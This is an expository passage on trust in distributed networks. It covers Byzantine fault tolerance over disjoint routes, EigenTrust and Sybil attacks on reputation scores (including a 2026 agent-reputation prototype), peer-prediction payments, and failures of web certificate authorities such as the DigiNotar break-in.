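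Hesterberg and colleagues also suggest that an attacker is more likely to compromise all of a network's nodes in one country than a mix from several. In that case, ten relays in one country are no safer than one, but relays in three countries are enough for a majority.

### Why 2f + 1 routes are enough

C sends a copy of its message along each of 2f + 1 disjoint routes. A faulty relay can spoil only the route it is on, so at least f + 1 copies arrive unaltered. A accepts a message once f + 1 routes have delivered the same content, because a false message can arrive on at most f routes. With two possible faults, A needs five routes and accepts content that arrives on at least three. A does not have to work out which relays lied, and the rule still works if the faulty relays deliver nothing.

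This guarantee assumes that C sends the same content along every route. A faulty C might not, and different recipients could then reach different conclusions. To agree despite this, the nodes can run OM and replace each direct message with a delivery over 2f + 1 routes. The network then behaves as if every two nodes had a direct link, and the requirement of 3f + 1 nodes still applies.

### What signatures change

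If C signs its message, A can discard altered copies instead of having to outvote them. The proof that 2f routes are too few also no longer works, as happened to the proof with six machines, because a faulty relay cannot sign for C. *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication* (Vaidya and Tseng, 2026) points out that one route of honest relays is then enough. A doesn't know which route that is, but any f + 1 disjoint routes must include at least one. With two possible faults, A therefore needs three routes instead of five. Only f routes would not be enough, because f faulty relays could block them all.

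Lamport and colleagues proved a related result about agreement for an extension of SM in which each general sends messages only to his neighbours. Let d be the largest number of links a message needs to travel between two loyal generals when only loyal generals relay it. With at most f traitors, the algorithm works if it runs for f + d rounds instead of f + 1. For example, with one traitor and d = 3, it takes four rounds instead of two. It can tolerate any number of traitors as long as the loyal generals remain connected through one another and it runs for enough rounds.

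Vaidya and Tseng give a stricter condition because they study a version in which every node starts with its own value and the result must be the value of some honest node. With signatures and a known limit on delays, this requires more than 2f nodes and a connectivity above f. Without a known limit, it again requires more than 3f nodes, even for approximate agreement, but a connectivity above f is still enough.

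All of this assumes that A has C's real public key. If A gets the key from B, B can supply a key of its own and sign messages in C's name. A could instead receive the key unsigned over 2f + 1 disjoint routes and use signatures from then on.

### Withholding

In a single chain, B can still drop or delay C's signed warning. A can use a time limit to detect that a message is missing, but cannot determine whether B or C is at fault.

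B can also mislead A by passing on only some of C's messages. Suppose C signs ten test results, three of which are failures, and B forwards only the seven passes. Every signature is valid, but A gets a false picture of C's work. If C numbers its results, A will notice gaps in the sequence. But if the failures are the last three, B can stop after number seven, and A will notice the omission only if it knows that ten were due.

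With f + 1 disjoint routes, up to f faulty relays cannot permanently suppress a signed message, because at least one route carries everything C sends. But *Reliable Communication in Hybrid Authentication and Trust Models* (Chotkan, Cox and colleagues, 2024) allows messages to take any length of time, so it guarantees only that they eventually arrive. If A has to pay B by Friday, C's warning may come too late.

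### Three routes, and a relay that two of them share

Extra routes also help when we replace the fixed limit f with a probability that each relay lies. Suppose C's message can only be "sound" or "flawed", and each route has a single relay that lies with probability 0.1, independently of the others. With one route, A accepts a false message with probability 0.1. With three disjoint routes and a majority vote, A accepts a false message only if at least two relays lie, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

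Now suppose two of the three routes use the same relay without A knowing. That relay passes on two of the three copies, so A accepts the false message if it lies and the true one if it is honest, whatever arrives by the third route. The probability of error is therefore 0.1, the same as with one route.

Signatures make a hidden shared relay less damaging. A faulty relay can only withhold a signed message, so A receives it unless every relay is faulty.

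| Routes from C to A | Unsigned: A accepts a false message | Signed: A receives no message |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Three, disjoint | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Three, two of which share their only relay | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Partial overlap between routes also makes a false majority more likely. Suppose each route still has a 0.1 chance of being false, but two of them share a relay that lies with probability 0.05, and the rest of their risk comes from separate relays. The unsigned majority is then false with probability about 0.062, more than twice the figure for disjoint routes.

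### Checking that routes are disjoint

A cannot rely on the relays to say where they got their copies, because a faulty relay can lie about that too. In the partial solution from Dolev's 1981 paper, each honest relay attaches to the message the name of the neighbour that handed it over. A faulty relay can invent the earlier part of the route, but it cannot keep its own name off, because the next honest node adds it. Every false copy therefore carries the name of at least one faulty relay, so f faulty relays cannot produce more than f false copies with disjoint recorded routes. If A accepts only content that arrives in f + 1 copies with disjoint recorded routes, it will never accept a false message as coming from an honest C, even without a map of the network. Dolev calls it surprising that the thresholds are the same whether or not the nodes have such a map.

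The limit f has to include every relay that falsifies a route, whatever its reason. Suppose B1 and B2 both get C's messages from a fourth node, D. B1 passes on every message faithfully but leaves D's name out of the route, because it does not want its client, A, to know its supplier. If D lies, A receives the same falsehood by two routes that look disjoint, and with f = 1 it accepts the falsehood. Dolev's theorem still holds, because two nodes, B1 and D, broke the rules. But B1 had an ordinary commercial motive and altered no message, so A might easily fail to count it as faulty. Similarly, if one party runs several relays under different names, each of them counts towards f.

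*Method for authenticating a channel in large-scale distributed systems*, a US patent, makes a similar criticism of an earlier technique, whose paths may share a single point of failure and so give users a false sense of security. However, sharing a relay is harmless if A has independent grounds to trust it. Chotkan and colleagues let a node ignore relays known to be trustworthy when it checks whether routes overlap.

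Picking out disjoint routes can be hard even when all the records are honest. Reiter and Stubblebine (1998), in *Resilient authentication using path independence*, studied chains of intermediaries in which each vouches for the next. They gave evidence that no efficient algorithm finds the largest set of independent chains, and proposed approximations. Chotkan and colleagues state that identifying disjoint paths takes exponential time.

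A faulty relay can also make A underestimate the number of routes. In an example by Hesterberg and colleagues, three disjoint routes exist, but a faulty relay denies having one of its links, so only two appear to exist. If A then relies on two routes and one of them passes through that relay, A can no longer tell which copy is true.

Their solution is to send the message along every possible route and record the relays on each. A then considers every group of up to f relays that might be faulty. For each group, A sets aside all copies that passed through any member and checks whether the remaining copies agree. If they do, A accepts that version of the message.

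This works because setting aside the relays that are actually faulty leaves only true copies. Suppose setting aside some other group also leaves copies that agree. The two groups together contain at most 2f relays, so if the connectivity is 2f + 1, at least one route avoids them both. All the relays on that route are honest, so it delivered the true message, and A keeps that copy whichever group it sets aside. The other copies A keeps agree with it, so they are true too. However, A may have to try many groups. With 50 relays and f = 5, there are more than two million groups of five.

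### Mapping an unknown network

A may want the network map itself, for example to check whether it has enough routes to C. *Discovering Network Topology in the Presence of Byzantine Faults*, which Nesterenko and Tixeuil first presented in 2006, examines when nodes that know only their own neighbours can learn the rest of the network without signatures. If every honest node must learn the map despite f faulty nodes, the connectivity has to exceed 2f. If it is enough that either the honest nodes learn the map or at least one of them detects a fault, the connectivity still has to exceed f.

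Even then, some links remain uncertain. Suppose D says that it supplies B1, and B1 denies it. Either D has made up the link or B1 is hiding it. A receives the same two statements in both cases, so a protocol that must never report a false link has to leave this one out. But A needs to know about links like this to tell whether its routes are separate.

Shlomi Dolev, Liba and Schiller (2012), in *Self-Stabilizing Byzantine Resilient Topology Discovery and Message Delivery*, described Nesterenko and Tixeuil's discovery algorithm as inconsistent and referred readers to its published errata. The impossibility results do not depend on that algorithm. In Dolev, Liba and Schiller's algorithm, each node sends out a list of its neighbours, and other nodes accept the list once f + 1 copies have arrived by disjoint recorded routes. The nodes then compare those routes with the lists they have accepted,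 and stop counting copies that supposedly travelled over links the lists contradict.

The algorithm recovers from any starting state, even with false messages already in transit, in time proportional to the number of nodes. It still requires 2f + 1 disjoint routes between every two honest nodes. Because it considers every possible route, the memory and communication it needs can grow exponentially. Nodes can reduce both by mapping only the network within a fixed number of links, but the 2f + 1 routes must then exist within that area. Shlomi Dolev and his colleagues also propose running the algorithm only occasionally, to set up shared secrets that allow more efficient communication in between.

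### How much evidence reaches A

Even when C's message gets through, A still has to judge whether C is reliable. A can collect signed findings from any other nodes that have checked C's work. Mallick and Chebolu (2026), in *What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?*, calculated how much A can learn from such findings when up to f of the other nodes may lie.

A has to decide whether C is reliable and some group of up to f nodes is lying, or C is unreliable and a possibly different group is lying. A finding from a node that lies in either explanation cannot help A choose between them. In a network where every two nodes have a direct link, A can therefore lose the evidence of 2f nodes, even though at most f of them lie. If some links are missing, A can lose more, because a relay that is faulty in both explanations also cuts off every node whose findings have to pass through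 it.

Mallick and Chebolu give an example with six nodes and f = 1. A has links to P and Q, which are also linked to each other, and the other three nodes form a line behind P. Three of the six nodes make informative observations, weighted 8 each, and the other three have a weight of 1 each. If P is faulty in both explanations, A can use only its own observations and Q's. Their total weight is 9 when Q is one of the informative nodes, but 2 when the informative nodes are the three behind P. After each node has made k observations, A's worst-case probability of error shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−9k) in the first arrangement and e^(−2k) in the second, although the links, the number of possible liars and the total evidence are the same.

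This result assumes that the observations are independent given the truth about C, so it does not cover nodes that only repeat what C says about itself. Under that assumption, no protocol can do better, however many messages the nodes exchange. A's own observations always count, because A is not lying to itself. In the chain from C through B to A, with one possible fault, A's own observations are the only evidence guaranteed to count.

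## EigenTrust and other scores computed from reported trust

A client choosing among thousands of strangers has few observations of its own, so large open systems usually give up on guarantees and compute a score from everybody's reports. The best-known method comes from file-sharing networks, where users download files from one another's computers and some offer fakes. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) combined users' download histories into a single score for each node that the whole network shares.

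### How EigenTrust computes a score

Each node first rates the others from its own experience. Node i's rating of node j, written s_ij, is the number of satisfactory downloads i has had from j minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. Suppose A has received nine good files and one bad one from B, two good ones from D, and one good and four bad from E. Its ratings of B, D and E are 8, 2 and −3.

Next, each node sets its negative ratings to zero and divides the rest by their sum:

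c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0)

A's normalised ratings are 0.8 for B, 0.2 for D and 0 for E. Normalising makes each node's ratings add up to 1, which prevents a lying node from giving its friends a rating of a million. But E, which cheated A four times, now has the same rating as a node that A has never dealt with.

To judge C, A asks the nodes it has rated and weights each answer by its trust in whoever gave it:

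t_AC = Σ_j c_Aj c_jC

Suppose A's normalised ratings of B and D are 0.8 and 0.2. If B rates C at 0.5 and D rates C at 0.1, also normalised, A's trust in C is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. A can then ask its friends' friends, and so on. Each round multiplies the list of scores t by Cᵀ, where the matrix C holds all the normalised ratings and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. After enough rounds the scores settle, and under mild conditions the final values are the same whichever node started asking. In a simulated network of 1,000 nodes, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

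A node's score is the share of time a visitor would spend there in the long run if they moved from node to node, choosing each next node with probability proportional to the current node's ratings.

A group of colluders can trap this visitor by rating only one another. Kamvar and colleagues therefore choose a few *pre-trusted* nodes, such as those of the network's designers, and send the visitor back to one of them from time to time:

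t⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − a)Cᵀt⁽ᵏ⁾ + ap

Here p divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted nodes, and a is the probability of jumping back to them. The computation starts from p and also uses p as the ratings of any node that has none.

A short calculation shows how much depends on a. Suppose the colluders give all their trust to each other, and a fraction e of everyone else's trust, weighted by score, leaks to them. Their combined score T then satisfies T = (1 − a)(T + e(1 − T)), which gives

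T = (1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

With a = 0, any leak eventually gives the colluders the entire score. With a = 0.2, a leak of 1 per cent gives them about 4 per cent of the score, and a leak of 5 per cent gives them 17 per cent. If a pre-trusted node is one of the colluders, the formula no longer applies and the defence fails, so Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few pre-trusted nodes.

EigenTrust assumes that trust passes along the chain, on the grounds that nodes which provide honest files are also likely to report honestly on others. This uses B's own work to judge B's word about C, though A had reason to judge them separately. The shared score also hides whether a supplier treats some customers better than others. Kamvar and colleagues let a node mix the global score with its own ratings, so that it can avoid a supplier that has served it badly but serves everyone else well.

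### Simulated attacks

Kamvar and colleagues tested the method in simulated networks, most of which had about 60 good nodes, including three pre-trusted ones. Good nodes passed on a fake by mistake in 5 per cent of downloads. The attackers connected to the busiest nodes and answered a large share of the queries.

When the attackers made up 40 per cent of the network and rated only one another, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake if users picked a source at random. With EigenTrust, about 10 per cent were fake, and the attackers gained almost nothing by colluding rather than acting separately.

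Attackers did better when they sometimes served genuine files. In a network of 53 good nodes and 20 attackers, the share of fake downloads peaked at 28 per cent, when the attackers served genuine files half the time. But they then had to stock and deliver real files.

In the most efficient attack, some attackers, whom Kamvar and colleagues call spies, served only genuine files to earn good ratings, then gave all their trust to partners who served only fakes. For 500 genuine uploads, the attackers got about 5,000 fake files downloaded, compared with about 2,500 when each attacker mixed good and bad files. The spies never served a bad file, so nobody had a reason to rate them down, and EigenTrust has no separate rating for the quality of a node's recommendations. It still did better than random choice. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues, in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*,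 later treated this kind of attack as EigenTrust's weak point and added measures adapted from web spam detection.

These results assume that the scores are computed correctly. In the full design, several other nodes compute each node's score, and a majority vote settles any disagreement. A colluding group with more than 40 per cent of the network could influence that vote.

A good average also does not protect A from a rare disaster. Kamvar and colleagues concede that EigenTrust does not stop a node that serves a virus once in every hundred requests and the authentic file otherwise. Similarly, a data supplier could do small jobs well for a year and then cheat on the first large one.

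Attackers can also exploit the way EigenTrust treats new nodes. If users always chose the node with the highest score, they would overload it and never choose new nodes. Users therefore choose nodes in proportion to their scores and send 10 per cent of their requests to nodes with a score of zero. An attacker can create thousands of new identities, which start with a score of zero, serve a fake file from each and then discard it. Honest newcomers are then so outnumbered that they rarely get a request. Kamvar and colleagues propose making identities harder to create, for example by requiring the user to solve a puzzle that computers cannot before creating each one.

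### One party, many identities

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this problem its name. *Sybil identities* are many apparent participants run by one party. Signatures do not prevent them, because anyone can generate as many keys as they like and sign validly with each. A recipient can use signatures to check that two messages came from the same key, but not that two keys belong to different people.

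Every threshold in the theory of Byzantine faults depends on the difference between identities and parties. A protocol that needs 3f + 1 nodes counts identities, but people usually assume that at most f are faulty because of a belief about parties, such as that few of them are dishonest. Suppose one attacker with 34 identities joins 67 honest nodes. The group now has 101 members and can tolerate 33 faults, so a single dishonest party can break it. If there were 670 honest nodes, the attacker would need 335 identities. Disjoint paths fail in the same way if one owner runs a relay on each of them.

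Douceur asked whether nodes could tell real participants from invented ones without a central authority. His model is kind to the defenders, since every message arrives and nobody can block anyone else. The only direct evidence that two identities are distinct is that together they do something one party could not, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. He proved four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If the test must admit an ordinary laptop, a data centre can pass as thousands.
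- Unless a node tests all identities at the same moment, one attacker can present any number of them in turn, reusing the same hardware.
- If a node also accepts anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch, then q dishonest parties can introduce an unlimited number of others. A smaller group can do the same if it has enough resources to pass the tests q times.
- If honest nodes run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can get one invented identity accepted for every q honest nodes.

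With 100 honest nodes and q = 5, the last result gives each attacker 20 identities, so a system that tolerates faults in a third of its identities tolerates them in only a sixtieth of its participants.

Douceur concluded that large systems cannot meet the conditions for safety without an authority that vouches for identities. Some systems rely on such an authority implicitly. For example, a storage system that names its nodes by their internet addresses depends on whoever allocates those addresses. Douceur pointed out that a proposed privacy feature of IPv6 would undo much of the protection this provides.

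### Scores that start from A

If A can't keep invented identities out, it can try to compute a score that no one can raise by inventing them. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no *symmetric* score has this property. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so renaming the nodes doesn't change it (Traupman, *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*).

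The following attack shows why. Suppose B has a low score and D has the highest in the network. B creates a fake copy of every node and has the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The network now contains two identical halves. Under a symmetric score, D and its copy must receive the same value because nothing in the ratings distinguishes them, so B now controls an identity that scores as high as D.

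To tell the original network from B's copy, the formula needs a starting point that B cannot copy. EigenTrust's pre-trusted nodes provide one, and without them the method is symmetric. A can also use itself as the starting point and count only trust that reaches C along a path of ratings from A. The copied network then scores zero unless somebody A can reach vouches for part of it.

Starting from A is necessary but not sufficient for resisting Sybil identities. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which path-based scores do resist them. In essence, a path must not gain value when B lengthens it, and B must not gain by splitting one path into several. Two familiar scores show how this can work. In the first, the value of a path is the product of its ratings, none of which exceeds 1, and C's score is the value of the best path from A. B's extra identities add paths, but none of these is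 worth more than the best path to B. The second score is *maximum flow*, which treats each rating as the capacity of a pipe. C's score is the largest total amount that can flow from A to C. If the pipes into B carry 0.9 in total, none of B's invented identities can receive more than 0.9, whatever ratings they give one another.

The best-path score ignores corroboration, so five independent recommendations count no more than the best one alone. Maximum flow does count corroboration, but B can still lower a rival's score by withdrawing a recommendation. If A rates B at 6 and C at 4, and B rates C at 5, then C's score is 9 and B's is 6. If B withdraws its rating of C, C's score falls to 4, below B's.

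An attacker can also exploit maximum flow by using many invented identities together. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose members do work for one another and choose whom to serve by reputation. They argued that the total score of all the attacker's identities matters, not just the highest one. Maximum flow computes each score separately, so it counts the same capacity into B again for every identity behind B. If B has earned enough trust for one favour, a hundred identities can each ask for one. They therefore class maximum flow as open to attacks in which the gain, relative to the honest work invested, grows without limit.

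### Ten invented vouchers

Designers of recent systems for AI agents have taken up scores that start from A, but starting from A does not help if the formula rewards splitting. In NostrAgent, a 2026 prototype, agents publish signed statements about each other's abilities through a network of message relays called Nostr. Each statement has a confidence w between 0 and 1. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, combine the paths p from A to C as follows:

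trust(A, C) = 1 − ∏ₚ (1 − d^|p| ∏ w)

The inner product multiplies the confidences along one path, |p| is the number of links in that path, and d is a decay factor (0.5 by default). The outer product covers all paths of up to four links. The formula treats each path as independent evidence, so C counts as untrustworthy only if every path is wrong.

Suppose A's confidence in B is 0.9 and A trusts nobody else. B's score is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If B vouches for C directly with full confidence, C scores 0.5² × 0.9 = 0.225. If B instead vouches for an invented identity that vouches for C, the path has three links and C scores only 0.5³ × 0.9 = 0.1125. The decay halves C's score for the extra link, but B can invent more identities.

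| Invented identities between B and C | C's score | Identity fees, in satoshis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 20,000 |

With six identities, C already scores 0.51, more than B, although everything A knows about C comes from B. The score is wrong because it assumes the paths are independent, when they all share the link from A to B. If each link's confidence times 0.5 is read as the probability that the link is sound, ten invented identities should give C about 0.42, and adding more could never raise C above 0.45. Even 0.42 is too high, because one party wrote all ten recommendations.

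Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge this bias and show that the overestimate is at most 1/16 in the simplest case, where two two-link paths share one link. They leave its size in real networks to future work. With ten longer paths, the overestimate is already more than a quarter.

The decay had mixed results in their own tests. With three bridges between the honest agents and the invented ones, it held an invented identity's score to 0.714, compared with 1.0 for an honest agent. Invented identities can score higher in other arrangements. Twenty behind a single link reach 0.91 in the example above, and a ring of twenty reached 0.998 in another of their tests.

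The remaining defence is the fee of 1,000 satoshis that NostrAgent charges per identity. A satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin, so at a bitcoin price of 100,000 dollars, the ten identities in the example would cost B ten dollars. Larsen and Moghaddam call their design Sybil-deterrent and say it is not formally Sybil-resistant. They note that the cost per identity never rises, and that an attacker who only has to clear a threshold pays much less than one who wants a perfect score. In their test, five identities costing 5,000 satoshis in total reached a score of 0.48. Such a fee may protect a weather query worth a few cents, but it would hardly discourage anyone competing for a contract worth thousands of dollars.

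NostrAgent also allows only positive statements, so that agents cannot use false accusations to harm others. As a result, an honest agent that received bad work from C can withdraw its recommendation but cannot publish a warning.

### Flow and random walks in TrustChain

TrustChain bases its scores on records of past dealings instead of opinions. Each participant keeps a chain of signed records, and every interaction adds matching half-records to both parties' chains. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) specifies how to compute a score from these records. It is an internet draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the body that writes internet standards, and it expires on 11 December 2026.

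The score is a product of three factors, each between 0 and 1:

trust = connectivity × integrity × diversity

Connectivity measures how strongly the records link a participant to a set of *seed* nodes, which have a score of 1 by definition. Integrity is the share of the participant's chain that passes verification. Diversity is the number of different partners divided by five, capped at 1. A participant with no link to a seed scores zero, so ten invented identities that deal only with each other all score zero.

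The draft computes connectivity with either maximum flow or MeritRank, a method based on random walks. In its maximum-flow example, A is the only seed and has had two interactions with B, and B has had one with C. All of A's outgoing flow can reach B, and half of it can reach C. The draft divides these values by three because full credit requires three independent paths. B, with two partners, scores 0.333 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.133. C, with one partner, scores 0.167 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.033.

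The division by three looks like a mistake. The flow is already a fraction of the seeds' total and cannot exceed 1, so connectivity is at most one third. The same limit applies to the score of any non-seed participant judged by this formula. The flow also measures the volume of business, not the number of independent paths, so B in the example gets the highest possible connectivity through a single link.

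The diversity factor also undoes what maximum flow achieves. Suppose B invents ten identities and records two interactions with one of them, and each of the ten records two interactions with each of the others. All of A's flow can then reach each identity through B, and each has at least nine partners, so each scores 0.333, the most the formula allows. B now has three partners and scores 0.2, less than the identities it invented, while the honest C still scores 0.033. Iftode writes that the total trust in such a cluster cannot exceed what flows into it from the colluding participants. That limit holds for each identity's flow but not for the sum, for the reason Stannat and colleagues gave.

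MeritRank replaces the flow with 10,000 random walks from the seeds. At each step, a walk either ends or, with probability 0.85, continues to a partner chosen in proportion to the number of shared records. A participant's connectivity depends on how often the walks visit it. The draft does not define this frequency exactly, but if it is the share of all visits, the shares add up to 1 and invented identities must split their visits. A walk makes 6.7 visits on average and the first is always to A, so everyone else receives at most 85 per cent of the visits. Ten invented identities can therefore average no more than 0.085 each, which gives a trust score below 0.03 under the formula, instead of 0.333.

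Random walks let B take C's share of the score, whereas maximum flow lets B multiply its own. Before the attack, B receives 46 per cent of the visits and C 13 per cent. If B records a great many interactions with its own identities, nearly every walk that reaches B stays among them. B's group then gets almost 85 per cent of the visits and C almost none, although C's dealings have not changed. Stannat and colleagues describe the same attack on personalised PageRank, a closely related method, where one extra identity and two heavy links are enough. Iftode warns that maximum-flow and random-walk scores are not comparable, so participants who want to compare scores must all use the same method.

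Under either method, the records show only that two parties dealt with each other, not whether the work was good. A client who received invented data from C adds as much to C's connectivity as a satisfied client does.

### Paying for truthful reports

All these scores use the reports as given and try to limit the damage from false ones. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) treats careless or dishonest feedback as a separate strategic problem, alongside Sybil attacks and users who escape a bad reputation by starting afresh. A could try to pay reporters so that honesty is their most profitable choice, but A cannot see whether C's work was sound, so it does not know which reports to reward.

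*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a solution called *peer prediction*, which pays each reporter according to how well its report predicts another reporter's. Suppose half of all suppliers are reliable. A client of a reliable supplier finds the work sound with probability 0.8, and a client of an unreliable one with probability 0.2. If B finds C's work sound, C is reliable with probability 0.8, and another client, D, will find C's work sound with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If B finds it flawed, the probability that D will find it sound is 0.32.

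A asks B for a report and converts it into a forecast q of the chance that D will report "sound". The forecast is 0.68 if B says "sound" and 0.32 if B says "flawed". A then pays B according to the forecast's accuracy, 1 − (1 − q)² if D says "sound" and 1 − q² if D says "flawed". This is a *proper scoring rule*, which pays the most on average when the forecast matches the forecaster's real belief.

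Suppose B found the work flawed and expects D to be honest. B earns 0.78 on average by reporting "flawed" and 0.65 by lying. The same holds with the answers reversed, so honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that B does best by being honest if everyone else is.

A's payment has to outweigh any reason B may have to lie. If B earns a commission of 13 dollars for praising C, A must multiply all payments by at least 100 so that the difference of 0.13 covers the commission. A then pays about 78 dollars for each honest report. A must also know the probabilities in advance, and the reporters must agree with them.

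Always saying "sound" without looking is also an equilibrium. If every client does this, each forecast gives "sound" a probability of 0.68, the predicted report is always "sound", and everyone earns 0.90. A client who deviates and says "flawed" earns only 0.54. The reports are then worthless to A, yet the reporters earn more than the 0.78 that honest reporting would earn them. They don't need to conspire, because "always say sound" is easy to guess. If B runs both reporters as Sybil identities, it can collect the higher payment every time without checking anything.

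Later work tried to remove these equilibria or make them less profitable. Jurca and Faltings designed payments that compare each report with several others, which can make honesty the better choice even for some coalitions. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a method that uses many similar tasks. A reporter earns a reward for agreeing with a peer about the same task and loses the same amount for agreeing with the peer's answer about a different task. In the example above, honest clients agree about the same supplier with probability 0.68 and about two unrelated suppliers with probability 0.5, so honesty earns 0.18 on average. Clients who always say "sound" agree every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. A also doesn't need to know the probabilities to use this method.

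It does not stop reporters who coordinate task by task. Suppose B's identities toss a shared coin for each supplier and report the result. Their reports always match for the same supplier and match half the time for different suppliers, so they earn 0.5, almost three times as much as honest clients. Honest but lazy reporters can have a similar effect if they all copy the quality figure that C publishes about itself. Their reports agree for a reason unrelated to C's work, and a payment based only on comparing reports cannot separate this agreement from agreement based on the work.

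Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown made this objection in 2016 and compared peer prediction with occasional checks by a trusted evaluator. They found that when reporters can coordinate on a signal that is easy to observe instead of doing the work, adding peer prediction can increase the number of checks needed to keep them honest. It was better to pay a flat fee for unchecked reports and reward accuracy only in checked ones. For A, this means paying someone to repeat a random sample of C's work.

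## Web certificate authorities: signed statements that were false

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it receives a public key that could belong to the bank or to someone who has intercepted the connection. The browser usually has no earlier connection to compare against, so it relies on a *certificate*, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular site name. Organisations called *certificate authorities* issue certificates and are supposed to check first that the applicant controls the name.

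The browser is A, the authority is B and the site is C. The certificate is a trust report only about C's identity, so a fraudulent shop can have a correct certificate.

### How a browser comes to trust a site

Each browser relies on a list of authorities, called a *root store*. A root authority on the list usually doesn't sign certificates for websites itself. It signs one for an *intermediate authority*, which signs the websites' certificates. The browser then makes four checks:

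1. The site holds the secret key that matches the public key in its certificate.
2. The certificate names the site the user asked for, and the intermediate authority's key signed it.
3. The root authority's key signed the intermediate's certificate.
4. The root authority is in the root store.

If all four succeed, the browser accepts the site's key. The user trusts the browser maker, which trusts the root authority, which trusts the intermediate. Most users have never heard of either authority. This is very close to the automatic transitivity that Christianson objected to, but browser makers set conditions. For example, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) tells authorities not to assume that trust is transferable and, where the law permits, requires at least 30 days' notice before a sale.

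Almost any authority in the root store can vouch for almost any site, and a browser accepts a single valid chain, so every additional authority adds risk. In a network with lying relays, extra routes made A safer because A required several of them to agree. If a root store held 100 authorities and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a break-in each year, the yearly chance of at least one break-in would be 63 per cent. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, concludes in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that one rogue authority is enough to put everyone at risk.

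### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government. An intruder broke into its network in 2011, and the security company Fox-IT investigated. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reported that the intruder entered the company's web servers on 17 June, reached the network segment with the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar kept its secret keys in a separate hardware module, which staff activated with smartcards. Control of a certificate server was enough to get signatures from any key that was already active, so the intruder did not have to steal a key.

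The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that their list was incomplete. One of the certificates covered every Google subdomain.

DigiNotar discovered the fraud on 19 July, after staff repaired an automated test that compared issued certificates with the company's office records. It revoked the false certificates it found, hired a security firm and believed by the end of July that it had contained the intrusion, but it had missed the Google certificate. It also did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised it for this in *Operation Black Tulip*.

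From 4 August, someone used the Google certificate on a large scale to impersonate Google to users in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. They call this a very rough guide to the number of people, since several users can share one address. The attacker could probably read the victims' email and steal their passwords.

The fraud became public on 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar had discovered it, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that Chrome had displayed. Chrome checked the certificates of Google's own sites against its own information about what they should look like, a technique called *certificate pinning*, so it did not depend entirely on DigiNotar's word. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on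 20 September.

Browsers could also check with DigiNotar whether a certificate was still valid, but this did not help. As was standard at the time, DigiNotar's server returned "good" for any serial number it had not marked as revoked, even one missing from the company's records. It returned "good" 654,313 times for the false Google certificate.

Investigators could not establish what had happened from DigiNotar's internal logs. Most of the logs were on servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. A server could therefore have issued false certificates even if its log contained no suspicious entries. The software might also have been able to issue a false certificate with the same serial number as a genuine one. As a result, nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers.

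### What a valid signature shows

The false Google certificate had a valid signature because it was signed with DigiNotar's key. As with B's signed reports, the signature showed where the statement came from but not whether it was true.

A signature identifies the signer only if nobody else can use the key. In October 2026 a researcher found that eight intermediate authorities belonging to the Indian company eMudhra had secret keys that were numbers smaller than 256, including one that was 4. Such a key should be a random number more than 100 digits long, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). For nearly 18 months, anyone could have found these keys in under a second and signed certificates with them.

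Another authority, Sectigo, had also signed certificates for all eight. This created a second chain to each key, but neither authority noticed that the keys were weak. Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates on the day of the researcher's report, and Microsoft did so three days later. Google later decided to stop trusting new certificates under eMudhra's remaining root. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the eight known keys.

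### Certificate Transparency

The DigiNotar case motivated a system called Certificate Transparency, which makes authorities' statements public. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe how it works:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends an advance version, called a *precertificate*, to a public log.
2. The log returns a *signed timestamp*, which is a promise to publish the entry within a fixed time.
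3. The authority usually puts the timestamp in the certificate. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without enough timestamps from logs they recognise.
4. *Monitors* read every new entry in the logs they watch, and can alert site owners to new certificates for their names.

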